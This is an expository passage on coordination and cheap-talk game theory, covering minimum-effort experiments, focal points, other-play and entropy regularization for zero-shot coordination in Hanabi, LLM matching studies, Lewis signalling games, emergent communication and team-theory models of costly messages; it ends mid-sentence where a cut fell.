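The best-known experiment on dominated equilibria is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. By Crawford's account, students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. A student's pay for each round, in dollars, was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

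The experimenters then announced the lowest effort, and the group played again. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same effort level is a strict equilibrium, whatever the level, and everyone does better at a higher level than at a lower one.

The researchers also ran the game without the charge for effort, and in groups of two.

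| Players | Charge for own effort | Choices over time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | $0.10 per unit | Widely spread at first; 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| The same groups, next | None | 84% at the highest effort at first; 96% by round 5 |
| The same groups, after that | $0.10 per unit | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 per unit | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
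| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 per unit | No clear trend |

Only the version without the charge is a common-payoff game, because every student in the group then earns $0.60 plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort. The bad equilibria remain, since if two students choose 1, neither can raise the minimum alone. But choosing 7 can never pay less than choosing anything else, and nearly everyone chose it. Crawford concludes that the students understood their incentives, and that uncertainty about one another led them to choose lower effort when effort had a cost.

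A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a student in a group of 15 is choosing between 7 and 1, and expects each of the others to choose one of those two. With the charge, 7 is better only if all 14 others are more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7 together. If they choose independently, each has to be more than 95 per cent likely to choose 7. In a pair, 7 is better if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose it. This helps to explain why fixed pairs did so much better than large groups, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the changing pairs had the same payoffs and did not improve. Fixed partners could also try a high effort for a few rounds to encourage each other.

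The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from making the payoffs identical, because removing the charge also made high effort free. A fairer comparison would keep the charge but have the 15 students pool their earnings and divide them equally, which would also make their payoffs identical. Everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium, but a student who chose 7 while the others chose 1 would cost each member of the group 4 cents, instead of losing 60 cents alone. By the same rough calculation, each of the others would have to be about 78 per cent likely to choose 7 for 7 to be worth choosing. That is less demanding than 95 per cent, but still hard to expect of 14 strangers.

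In later experiments by the same researchers, each student's pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close the student came to it. With a few small exceptions, groups of nine settled within 5 or 10 rounds on the equilibrium that matched their first-round median. Some groups therefore reached a better equilibrium than others only because of how they happened to start.

### Teams that all follow the same rule

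Some teams can choose only among symmetric plans, in which every member follows the same rule. A company may give every employee in a certain job the same instructions, and copies of one AI program may all use the same policy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both taxis must follow the same rule and nothing tells them apart, the best they can do is toss separate coins, which gives an average of 1.5. This is an equilibrium because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other gets an average of 1.5 wherever it goes.

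Emmons and colleagues proved a stronger form of the symmetric result. A symmetric plan is a *local optimum* if no small change made by all the interchangeable players together would improve it. They showed that every such plan is a Nash equilibrium, so even a large change by one player would not help. Suppose instead that one player could gain by switching to some action, and let all the interchangeable players shift a tiny probability *ε* towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them does something different as a result is roughly proportional to *ε*, and in that case the team gains on average. The chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to *ε*², so for a small enough *ε* the gain outweighs any harm from those cases. The shared change would then improve the plan, so the plan could not have been a local optimum.

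This matters when engineers train one policy for a whole team through a series of small improvements. When the improvements stop, the engineers might try training one agent separately. If the shared policy has reached a local optimum, that cannot improve the team's payoff, and they have to change at least two agents at once.

The result also means that a team can get stuck on a worse plan. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots all use the same rule and try for the better plan, their best option is to choose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, which succeeds only about 39 per cent of the time. The best symmetric plan is therefore for all of them to choose *a*, and no small change to that plan improves it, even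 if the change treats the robots differently.

The taxis can escape more easily. If one leans slightly towards the workplace, the other does better by going to the home-bound group, and from there they can reach a payoff of 2. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside some special cases, a symmetric local optimum can withstand small changes by several players exactly when no player randomizes. They also generated games with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions per player. The best symmetric plan they found involved randomizing in 36 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the game. A slight difference between copies could therefore upset many such plans, though it could also lead the team to a better one.

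### Asking what "we" should do

In the hospital, the doctor and the assistant should each switch to the new treatment if the other will, and stay with the old one if the other will. If they reason only from best responses, they cannot tell which treatment to choose, although most people would think the new one was obviously right.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people can settle such cases by *team reasoning*. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?", finds the joint plan that is best for the group, and carries out their own part of it, rather than choosing based on what their partner will probably do. Both players would then choose the new treatment in the hospital and top in the climbing game.

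Choosing what is best for "us" works only if the partner reasons in the same way. A first player who chooses top in the climbing game for this reason gets −30 if the second player chooses middle. Crawford makes a similar point about the minimum-effort game. The highest effort is obviously the best aim for the group, but a student has reason to choose it only if the others are likely to find this obvious too, and to trust that everyone else does. Sugden accepted a condition of this kind, that members should do their part only when they have reason to be confident that the others will do theirs.

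Bacharach allowed for partners who might not reason as a team, and his approach can make a team more cautious. Suppose the doctor and the assistant each reason as a team member with probability *w*, independently, and otherwise stay with the old treatment out of habit. If their rule is to switch whenever they reason as a team member, their expected payoff is 10*w*² + 7(1 − *w*)². If they always stay, it is 7. Switching is better only when *w* is more than 14/17, or about 82 per cent. With *w* at 70 per cent, the switching rule has an expected payoff of about 5.5, so they should keep the old treatment. Yet if both had already adopted the switching rule, neither would want to go back alone, because a doctor who is 70 per cent sure that the assistant will switch expects 7 from the new medicine and only 2.1 from the old one. Their attempt to adopt the better treatment would have left them in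 another dominated equilibrium.

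## What happens when several plans are equally good?

A doctor and an assistant who ask what "we" should do will both choose the new treatment, because it is better. Asking this doesn't help them choose when several plans tie for best. Suppose ten treatments work equally well, each with its own medicine and diet, and the patient recovers only if the medicine and the diet belong to the same treatment. If the doctor and the assistant can't talk, each has ten choices and no reason to prefer any of them.

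Game theorists call this problem *pure coordination*. In the simplest version, two players each choose one of *n* options and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A player who chooses at random matches with probability 1/*n*, whatever the partner does. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that no player can guarantee a better chance, because a partner who chooses at random matches any choice with probability 1/*n*. To do better, the players need something that makes one option stand out to both.

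### Focal points

In one of several similar experiments described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Two people could meet just as well in a library or a bar, but the station was a traditional meeting place, and each student could expect others to think of it. An option that people tend to choose because it stands out is called a *focal point*.

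In another of his questions, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. Three people choosing at random among the six possible orders would agree one time in 36. But 9 of 12 people in the first role wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. At those rates, three players would all write ABC about 55 per cent of the time.

The players here coordinate by using the alphabet, which is not part of the payoffs. Players who don't share an alphabet, a city or names for their options need another way to tell the options apart.

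### Using the past to tell options apart

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who play the same game repeatedly. Even if all the options look alike at the start, the players can soon recognize one as the option they chose last time and use it as a precedent.

Suppose two players face three unmarked levers, arranged differently for each of them, and earn 1 whenever they pull the same one. After each round, they see which lever the other pulled. In the first round they can only choose at random, and they match one time in three. If they match, they both keep pulling that lever. If they don't, exactly one lever is left that neither has pulled, so they can both pull it and match in the second round. Their first match takes 1.67 rounds on average.

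Coordinating is harder with two levers than with three, because after a mismatch there is no untouched lever for both players to choose. If they both stay or both switch, they will miss again. They have to keep tossing coins until they match, which takes two rounds on average.

With more levers, they could choose at random between the two they pulled in the first round. If there are *n* levers, their first match then takes 3 − 2/*n* rounds on average, which is fewer than three even with a hundred levers. If they chose at random among all hundred every time, it would take a hundred rounds on average.

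But both players have to use the same method. If they pull different levers out of four, two levers have been pulled and two have not. If both then choose at random from the same pair, they have a 50 per cent chance of matching, but if they choose from different pairs, they are certain to miss. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, found the same difficulty in games where players must settle into different roles. If their interests coincide exactly, several conventions may be equally good, so they have to coordinate on which one to use. A slight conflict of interest often leaves only one best convention, which makes the problem easier.

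Haller and Crawford also found that players may start with an action that looks like a mistake, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Suppose there are two levers, two rounds and a bell. If either player rings the bell, both get 0.4 for that round. Within a single round, tossing a coin between the levers is never worse than ringing the bell, and it is better if the partner pulls a lever. Players who use only the levers average 1.25 over the two rounds. If each player rings the bell in the first round with probability 0.23, the average rises to about 1.28. When only one player rings, the lever the other pulled stands out, and both can pull it in the second round.

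### Private conventions

Engineers often train game-playing programs by *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing only with copies of itself. In a team game, the copies can settle on a convention that no outsider knows.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same one, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A program trained by self-play, with copies of itself as partners, settles on one of the nine at random. Two programs from separate training runs will therefore match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better with the tenth lever, the only one that both can pick out from the rules alone, but self-play never chooses it because copies can get 1 from the others.

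*Zero-shot coordination* means that programs that haven't trained together play well the first time they meet. Their designers are allowed to agree on a training method, but not on what the programs will do.

Researchers often test this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Players can agree on extra meanings for hints. One self-play program studied by Hu and colleagues used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but another program responded to that hint by playing its second card.

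### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues proposed a change to self-play, called *other-play*:

1. The designers list the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of renaming its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, they can reshuffle the nine levers that pay 1. In Hanabi, they can rename the five colours in 120 ways.
2. At the start of each training game, the computer draws one of these symmetries at random for each player. A card that is red for one copy of the program may be blue for the other.
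3. The copies play the game, each using its own names.
4. The training method adjusts the program to raise its average score over many such games.

The goal of self-play is to maximize *J*(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the players use rules π₁ and π₂. The goal of other-play is to maximize the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. Under other-play, a program that always pulls its "lever 7" in the lever game averages only 1/9, because its partner's lever 7 could be any of the nine interchangeable levers. Every symmetry leaves the 0.9 lever unchanged, so it still scores 0.9, and the program learns to choose it.

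In two-player Hanabi, programs trained by an existing self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with partners from other training runs. With other-play, they averaged 23.93 and 15.32. Training the programs to also predict whether each card could be played or discarded raised the average with partners from other runs to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

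Some private conventions survived. One program used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and renaming the colours doesn't change that meaning.

Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. A third mistake ended the game, but players kept the points they had. The other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. This small test suggests that removing arbitrary conventions helps with human partners too.

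### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that designers who can't share names for actions would do best if they all used other-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that this argument assumes only one plan gets the highest other-play score.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, and the players see each other's choice after the first round. They choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. Both plans have an expected total score of 0.5, so other-play has no basis for preferring one. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the expected total falls to −0.5.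 In the researchers' experiments, other-play learned the two plans about equally often. The researchers suggest that such ties may explain some of the gap of more than 8 points between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners in Hanabi.

Their remedy is to train several programs, score each with the same arbitrary formula, and keep the highest-scoring one. They proved that this solves their formal version of the problem, but they find it unsatisfying. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula have made the sort of private arrangement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. "Repeat what worked" would be a natural way to break the tie between the two levers, but some games have no such principle.

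### A simpler method that does better

The best recent Hanabi scores come from ordinary self-play with one change, a larger bonus during training for keeping choices random (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). With a small bonus, if one copy of the program slightly favours one of two equivalent actions, the other copy gains by favouring it too, and the preference grows into a convention. With a large enough bonus, the preference disappears. After training, each program always took the action it had given the highest probability.

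| Players | Small bonus: familiar partners | Small bonus: unfamiliar partners | Large bonus: familiar partners | Large bonus: unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The best earlier score with unfamiliar partners in the two-player game was 24.30. Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized version of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same joint plan wherever training starts, and that this plan respects all the game's symmetries. Unlike other-play, this method doesn't require the designers to list the symmetries first.

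The plan may still be a poor one. In one of their small games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can show it to the second player, which reduces the team's reward. The second player earns the team 10 by naming the pet correctly and loses 10 by naming it wrongly. Either player can instead stop the game for a reward of 1. When showing the pet reduces the reward by 3, the method finds the right plan, which is worth 7. When the reduction is 8, showing the pet would still be worth 2, but the first player learns to stop, because the second player chooses so randomly during training that showing the pet earns less on average than stopping. In a larger cooperative game called Yokai, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners closed only when the bonus was so large that the programs learned very little.

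The unfamiliar partners in these tests came from the same code with a different random start, whereas independent engineers would write different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play for Yokai and keeping the 11 that played well enough with their own copies. Programs averaged 4.89 with unfamiliar partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is reassuring for other-play, but the test covered only one game.

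Language models bring conventions from human writing to Hanabi, and these can clash too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small version of the game in which a single mistake lost the game. GPT 5.2 held two 1s, one of which had been marked by an earlier hint. Gemini 3 Pro gave another hint about 1s, intending GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked card. But GPT 5.2 applied a convention that many human players follow, that people hint only at cards that will be useful later. It therefore treated both cards as safe and played the older one, which duplicated a card already on the table, and the team scored 0.

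### People and language models in matching games

Ballestero and colleagues compared how well people and language models find focal points. They asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group could give any valid answer. The second could earn a $1 bonus by matching another participant, and the third could earn it by giving a different answer. The models received similar instructions but no money, and each answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its earlier answers.

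The table shows how often two independent answers were the same.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Try to match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Try to differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

People and models both responded to the incentive, but models were much better at matching and people were better at differing. The models chose the number 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time when any number would do, but 78.8 per cent of the time when they had to match, so they did more than repeat their usual answers.

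Differing should be easier than matching, because a player who chooses at random among *n* answers will differ from the partner with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is nearly 1 when the task is to name a city. But a program that always gives the same answer will match its copy even when the goal is to differ. The models came closer to this extreme than people did, though they varied widely. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85 per cent of the time when trying to match and 12 per cent when trying to differ, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90 per cent of the time whatever the instruction. Models differed more often when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Raising the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output also helped them differ, but made them worse at matching.

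The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, before the current generation of models. They also paired people only with people and models only with models. The 72 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often an AI assistant that couldn't contact its user would go where the user was waiting.

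## Why can free talk between aligned players carry no information?

The players in the matching games could not talk to each other. Talking might not solve their problem, because words are a convention too, and the speaker and the listener may not share it. Game theorists study this with models of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that bind nobody and affect payoffs only through what the listener does.

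Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, point out that adding cheap talk to a game never removes an equilibrium. If everyone else ignores messages and acts as before, a player's own messages have no effect, and the player can do no better than to act as before too. So a doctor and an assistant who are stuck with the old treatment could stay stuck even if they could talk by telephone.

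### Lewis's signalling game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used a small game to argue that signals can get their meaning by convention. A sender sees the state and sends a message to a receiver, who sees only the message and then acts. Each state has one right action, and both players get 1 if the receiver takes it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the assistant now knows for certain whether the patient has illness A or illness B, which are equally likely. The assistant holds up a red or blue card, and the doctor chooses the medicine. If the assistant shows red for A and blue for B, and the doctor reads the cards that way, the patient always gets the right medicine and the payoff is 1. The opposite code works just as well. Lewis called each of these codes a *signalling system*.

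Let *p* be the probability that the assistant shows red when the illness is A, and *q* the probability of red when it is B. Let *r* be the probability that the doctor gives medicine A after a red card, and *s* the probability of medicine A after a blue one. The expected payoff is then

1/2 + (*p* − *q*)(*r* − *s*)/2.

The difference *p* − *q* measures how much the card depends on the illness, and *r* − *s* measures how much the medicine depends on the card. In a *babbling equilibrium* both are zero, and the payoff is 0.5. Because the doctor ignores the card, the assistant cannot raise the payoff by choosing cards more carefully. Because the card is unrelated to the illness, the doctor cannot raise the payoff by using it. To do better, the doctor and assistant have to change together and pick the same code. If they pick opposite codes, the patient always gets the wrong medicine and the payoff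 falls to 0.

### Partial communication

With three states, the players can also get stuck sharing only part of the information. Suppose there are three equally likely illnesses, A, B and C, each with its own medicine, and the assistant has a red, a blue and a green card. The assistant shows red for both A and B, and shows either blue or green for C. After a red card the doctor tosses a coin to choose between medicines A and B, and after blue or green the doctor gives medicine C. Patients with C always recover and the others recover half the time, so the expected payoff is 2/3.

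Game theorists call this *partial pooling*. Three cards are enough to distinguish three illnesses, but the assistant uses two of them for the same illness. Neither player can improve on this alone. If the assistant shows green for B, the doctor gives medicine C, which is wrong. If the doctor answers green with medicine B, that is also wrong, because the assistant shows green only for C.

The doctor and assistant can escape this if the assistant happens to stop using green. The doctor's plan for a green card then makes no difference, so it could change to medicine B by accident. The assistant would then gain by showing green for B, which would give them a full signalling system.

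### New messages in a language both already know

Babbling between a real doctor and assistant seems absurd, because the assistant could just say "the patient has illness B". Joseph Farrell made this objection precise in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). He assumed that the players share a language, so the listener understands an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it. The listener should believe a claim such as "I am in this group of states" if the senders in that group, and no others, would gain from being believed. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no such claim upsets it.

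Babbling fails this test in Lewis's game. Suppose the doctor always gives medicine A. An assistant whose patient has illness B would gain if the doctor believed the claim "illness B", but an assistant whose patient has illness A would lose. Partial pooling fails for the same reason. Full signalling passes because every patient already gets the right medicine, so nobody can gain from a new claim.

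More familiar tests of equilibria don't rule out babbling. They restrict what the listener may conclude from messages that nobody sends in equilibrium, but a babbling sender can send every message at random, which leaves none unsent. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) make this point in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. They also note that Farrell's test can reject every equilibrium of a game when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

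They propose a milder condition for games in which the sender's information runs from low to high and the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. An equilibrium satisfies *no incentive to separate* if a sender with the lowest information does at least as well in it as they would by proving that information. Suppose the right dose for the patient is 0, 1/2 or 1, each equally likely, and the assistant always wants 0.1 more than the doctor does. Each loses the square of the distance between the dose given and the dose they want. When the patient needs 0, the assistant wants 0.1. Under babbling the doctor gives 1/2, so the assistant loses 0.4² = 0.16. With proof that the patient needs 0, the doctor would give 0 and the assistant would lose only 0.01, so babbling fails the condition. In the standard version of the model, under a common technical assumption, only the most informative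 equilibrium satisfies it.

The condition doesn't formally apply to players who agree exactly, or to illnesses that have no natural order, but part of the reasoning carries over. Chen and colleagues assume a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. Suppose one doctor in a hundred takes the assistant's words literally, and assistants cannot tell which doctor it is. If the other doctors ignore what their assistants say, telling them the truth does no harm, and telling the literal doctor the truth helps that doctor's patients. Every assistant should therefore tell the truth, and once they do, every doctor should listen.

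A few honest assistants would not always be enough to change the doctor's decision. Suppose illness A has probability 0.6, illness B has probability 0.4, and the other assistants name A or B at random. A doctor who hears "illness B" should act on it only if more than 20 per cent of assistants are honest, because otherwise A is still at least as likely.

*Private Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a sender who has a customary way of speaking and incurs a small payoff penalty for departing from it. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the model's well-behaved equilibria do not approach babbling. But the customary way of speaking carries some information from the start. These arguments make babbling implausible for people who already share a language, but they don't explain how people could come to share one.

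### The secret handshake

Evolutionary arguments are meant to work without a shared language. They start from a population in which successful plans spread through birth, imitation or learning. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson described a mutant that can upset any stable but inferior way of playing. The mutant carries a signal that has no direct effect on payoffs, and it treats others differently depending on whether they carry the signal too. He called this the secret handshake.

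Suppose all the doctors and assistants in a large region use the old treatment, which is worth 7, and nobody ever whistles before starting work. A few newcomers whistle, use the new treatment with anyone who whistles back, and use the old one with everybody else. The newcomers get 10 with each other and 7 with the others, so their average is higher than everyone else's and their plan spreads.

Nobody has to invent the whole handshake at once. Kim and Sobel reach the same end in small steps:

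1. Nobody whistles, so a plan for answering a whistle costs nothing. Some players drift into answering with the new treatment, and by chance everyone may come to do so.
2. Somebody who whistles and uses the new treatment now gets 10, so others copy this.
3. Once everyone gets 10, no change of plan that lowers a player's payoff can enter, so the population stays there.

Kim and Sobel proved that, if one outcome is best for both players, the population reaches it with probability one. Their model has a finite population and at least two messages, and players don't randomize. Only one player changes plan at a time, and never to a plan that does worse against the current population. Any plan that does at least as well has some chance of replacing a poor performer's plan. They warn that the process could be slow. When interests conflict, it may keep returning to inefficient outcomes.

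Karl Wärneryd found a related result in 1993 for games in which the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. If nobody randomizes, then in any *evolutionarily stable* state (one in which a rare mutant does worse than the rest), the receiver can work out what the sender knows.

Babbling assistants who randomize can leave newcomers without an unused message. If babbling assistants always show a red card, newcomers can use blue to signal to each other. But suppose babbling assistants show both colours at random, illness A has probability 0.6, and babbling doctors always give medicine A, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A newcomer doctor who follows a babbling assistant's cards is right only half the time. If everyone is equally often a doctor and an assistant, newcomers do worse than babblers until they make up more than 10 per cent of the population. If the two illnesses are equally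 likely, babbling doctors are also right only half the time, so even a few newcomers do better than the babblers.

The number of messages matters too. In *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Schlag (1993) studied a single population whose members all start in the same position. He found that with enough messages, some stable set of plans comes as close as one likes to the best payoff. But he could guarantee this for every stable set only when players have at most two strategies in the original game.

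### Learning from successes

Players can also learn a code by repeating what worked. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple version that uses urns. The assistant has one urn for each illness, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. The doctor has one urn for each colour of card, each holding a ball for medicine A and a ball for medicine B. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. If the patient recovers, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

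At first both players choose at random, and the expected payoff is 0.5. Suppose the first patient has illness A, the assistant shows red and the doctor gives medicine A. Now *p* and *r* are both 2/3, while *q* and *s* are still 1/2, so the expected payoff rises to about 0.514. The success has moved both players towards the same code, which makes the next success slightly more likely. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and colleagues proved in 2009 that, with two equally likely states, such learners reach a signalling system with probability one. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), which Skyrms co-wrote, notes that the players need not know they are in a communication game.

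This result holds only when there are two equally likely states. With more states, urn learners have some chance of ending up in partial pooling. Evolution can get stuck in a similar way. Christina Pawlowitsch showed in 2007 that Lewis games with as many signals as states have infinitely many plans that are *neutrally stable* even though communication is imperfect, meaning that a rare mutant cannot do better than the rest. In the example with three illnesses, the players cannot use green to get out of partial pooling as long as assistants keep using it for C.

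Simon Huttegger found that a population can keep babbling even when there are only two states, if one is more likely than the other. Suppose illness A has probability 0.6 and illness B has probability 0.4. After seeing a blue card, the doctor should give medicine B only if the assistant shows blue more than 1.5 times as often for B as for A. Small accidental differences therefore don't change the doctor's choice, and the assistant has no reason to enlarge them. When the illnesses are equally likely, any difference gives the doctor a reason to choose the medicine based on the card.

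Who talks to whom also affects the outcome. According to *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), traditional models of large, randomly mixing populations always produce a single signalling system in the game with two states. When players can form lasting connections, they may instead settle on a hybrid, in which one player uses red to mean A but reads it as B, and the partner does the reverse. The two understand each other perfectly, but each would misunderstand a player who used the same strategy as their own.

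### Experiments with people

To test whether people can create a code, experimenters have to give them messages that mean nothing beforehand. Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle did this in 1998, and small groups developed conventions of meaning fairly quickly, as *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports. Later experimenters relied heavily on the same methods and found that meaning could emerge in various settings.

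Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, tested Farrell's idea with and without a common language. When the messages had literal meanings, people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often if it was neologism-proof. Senders departed from an equilibrium roughly when a new claim would have been credible, and receivers seemed to understand why. Without a common language, a new message could still acquire a meaning that upset a fully revealing equilibrium, but this happened less often when the equilibrium was neologism-proof. Credibility therefore seems to matter even while people are still working out what the messages mean. These results concern when people abandon full communication, so they are only indirect evidence on how people escape babbling.

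### Messages between trained agents

Engineers who train several programs together often give them a channel and hope that they will learn to use it, which researchers call *emergent communication*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that if the channel is useless when training ends, the programs may have converged to the babbling equilibrium. In that case, a better optimizer would not help, and the engineers need some way to steer the programs towards another equilibrium.

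In the payoff formula for the two cards, a small change by either player alone has no effect on the payoff at exact babbling, so a training method that adjusts each program separately toward higher payoffs has no direction to follow. Random variation can still get learning started. In simulations from *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a sender trained by reinforcement learning began by babbling and ended with highly informative messages. Senders that began by revealing everything ended with somewhat higher payoffs, though none continued to reveal everything.

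A communication channel can look useful when it isn't. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), by Ryan Lowe and colleagues, distinguishes two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or intends to do. *Positive listening* means that a message changes another agent's beliefs or behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) recounts that Lowe and colleagues found cases where agents learned positive signalling without positive listening.

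Suppose the assistant always shows the right card and the doctor always gives medicine A. The cards would match the illnesses perfectly, but the payoff would be the same as with no cards. This is not a babbling equilibrium, because the doctor could do better by acting on the cards. Messages may also become informative by accident, for example when the same neural network produces both an agent's message and its action, so that the message reflects the action whether or not anyone uses it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) therefore recommends measuring how much messages change the receiver's actions.

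Even agents that listen may understand the messages differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports pairs of agents that coordinated perfectly while interpreting the same signals differently. When a third agent joined such a pair, the group could not get back to the best behaviour. Groups that already shared an interpretation did recover when a fourth agent joined. The hybrid code with two cards suggests why the pairs failed. It works only between two players who use opposite versions of it, and among any three players, at least two must use the same version.

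In much recent work, including several studies listed in *GlossoGen* (2026), language models play Lewis games. These models have already learned human languages, so they start close to the situation Farrell assumed, in which a listener can understand a new message the first time it appears. They can still misinterpret each other's messages, as GPT 5.2 did when it applied the wrong convention to Gemini 3 Pro's hint in Hanabi.

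## How much should a team communicate when communication is costly?

Cheap talk is costless by definition, but real messages take time to write and read. A team should send a message if and only if it raises the expected shared payoff by more than its cost, that is, if *V*₁ − *V*₀ > *c*, where *V*₀ is the best expected payoff without the message, *V*₁ is the best with it once everyone has adjusted their decision rules, and *c* is the cost. Team members may therefore leave one another partly ignorant even though nobody has anything to hide. For example, the doctor and the assistant should not compare their test results if doing so would take too long.

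The rule is harder to apply to several messages at once, because the value of one message can depend on which others are sent. This did not happen in the example with two interacting drugs, where each member's message was worth 1/3 whether or not the other member also sent one.

### A bakery's delivery drivers

McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961) applied Marschak and Radner's theory to the sales force of a wholesale bakery, which he chose because it was simple and easy to quantify. The bakery's drivers are also its salesmen. Each visits the same grocery stores every day, decides how much bread to leave, and returns in the evening to order bread for the next day. McGuire defined the organisation as the way the drivers jointly form these orders, and left out prices, advertising and the search for new customers.

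In a small invented version of the problem, two drivers each learn whether their own route will need one or two loads of bread tomorrow, with equal probability. Every load sold earns 10. The ovens can bake three loads, and a fourth needs a night shift that costs 16, so baking it loses 6.

| Who tells whom | Orders when both routes are busy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Two loads each | 26 |
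| The first driver tells the second | Two loads and one load | 27.5 |
| Each tells the other | Two loads and one load | 27.5 |

The first call is worth 1.5 and the second is worth nothing, because one driver who knows about both routes is enough to prevent the night shift. The drivers can also save half the calls if the first driver calls only when the route is busy, since the second driver can then infer from silence that the route is quiet. Each call is then worth making if it costs less than 3, provided that calls always get through.

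### Arrow's resource managers

Arrow studied a team in which each of *n* managers controls one resource. A joint product needs one unit of every resource for each unit of output, so output equals the smallest contribution. Manager *i* can put whatever they keep back to another use, worth *w*ᵢ per unit. The *w*ᵢ add up to less than 1, since otherwise the joint product would never be worth making. Each manager sees only their own supply, *x*ᵢ, and knows how likely the others are to have various amounts.

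If they all knew the smallest supply, each would contribute exactly that much. Without this knowledge, a manager who contributes a little more raises output only if everyone else is contributing more too. That becomes less likely as the contribution grows, while the value of the other use stays the same. Arrow showed that the best rule is therefore a ceiling, *x**. Each manager contributes everything up to the ceiling and keeps the rest. The ceiling is the same for everyone, because anything above the lowest ceiling would go to waste. When the supplies are independent, it solves

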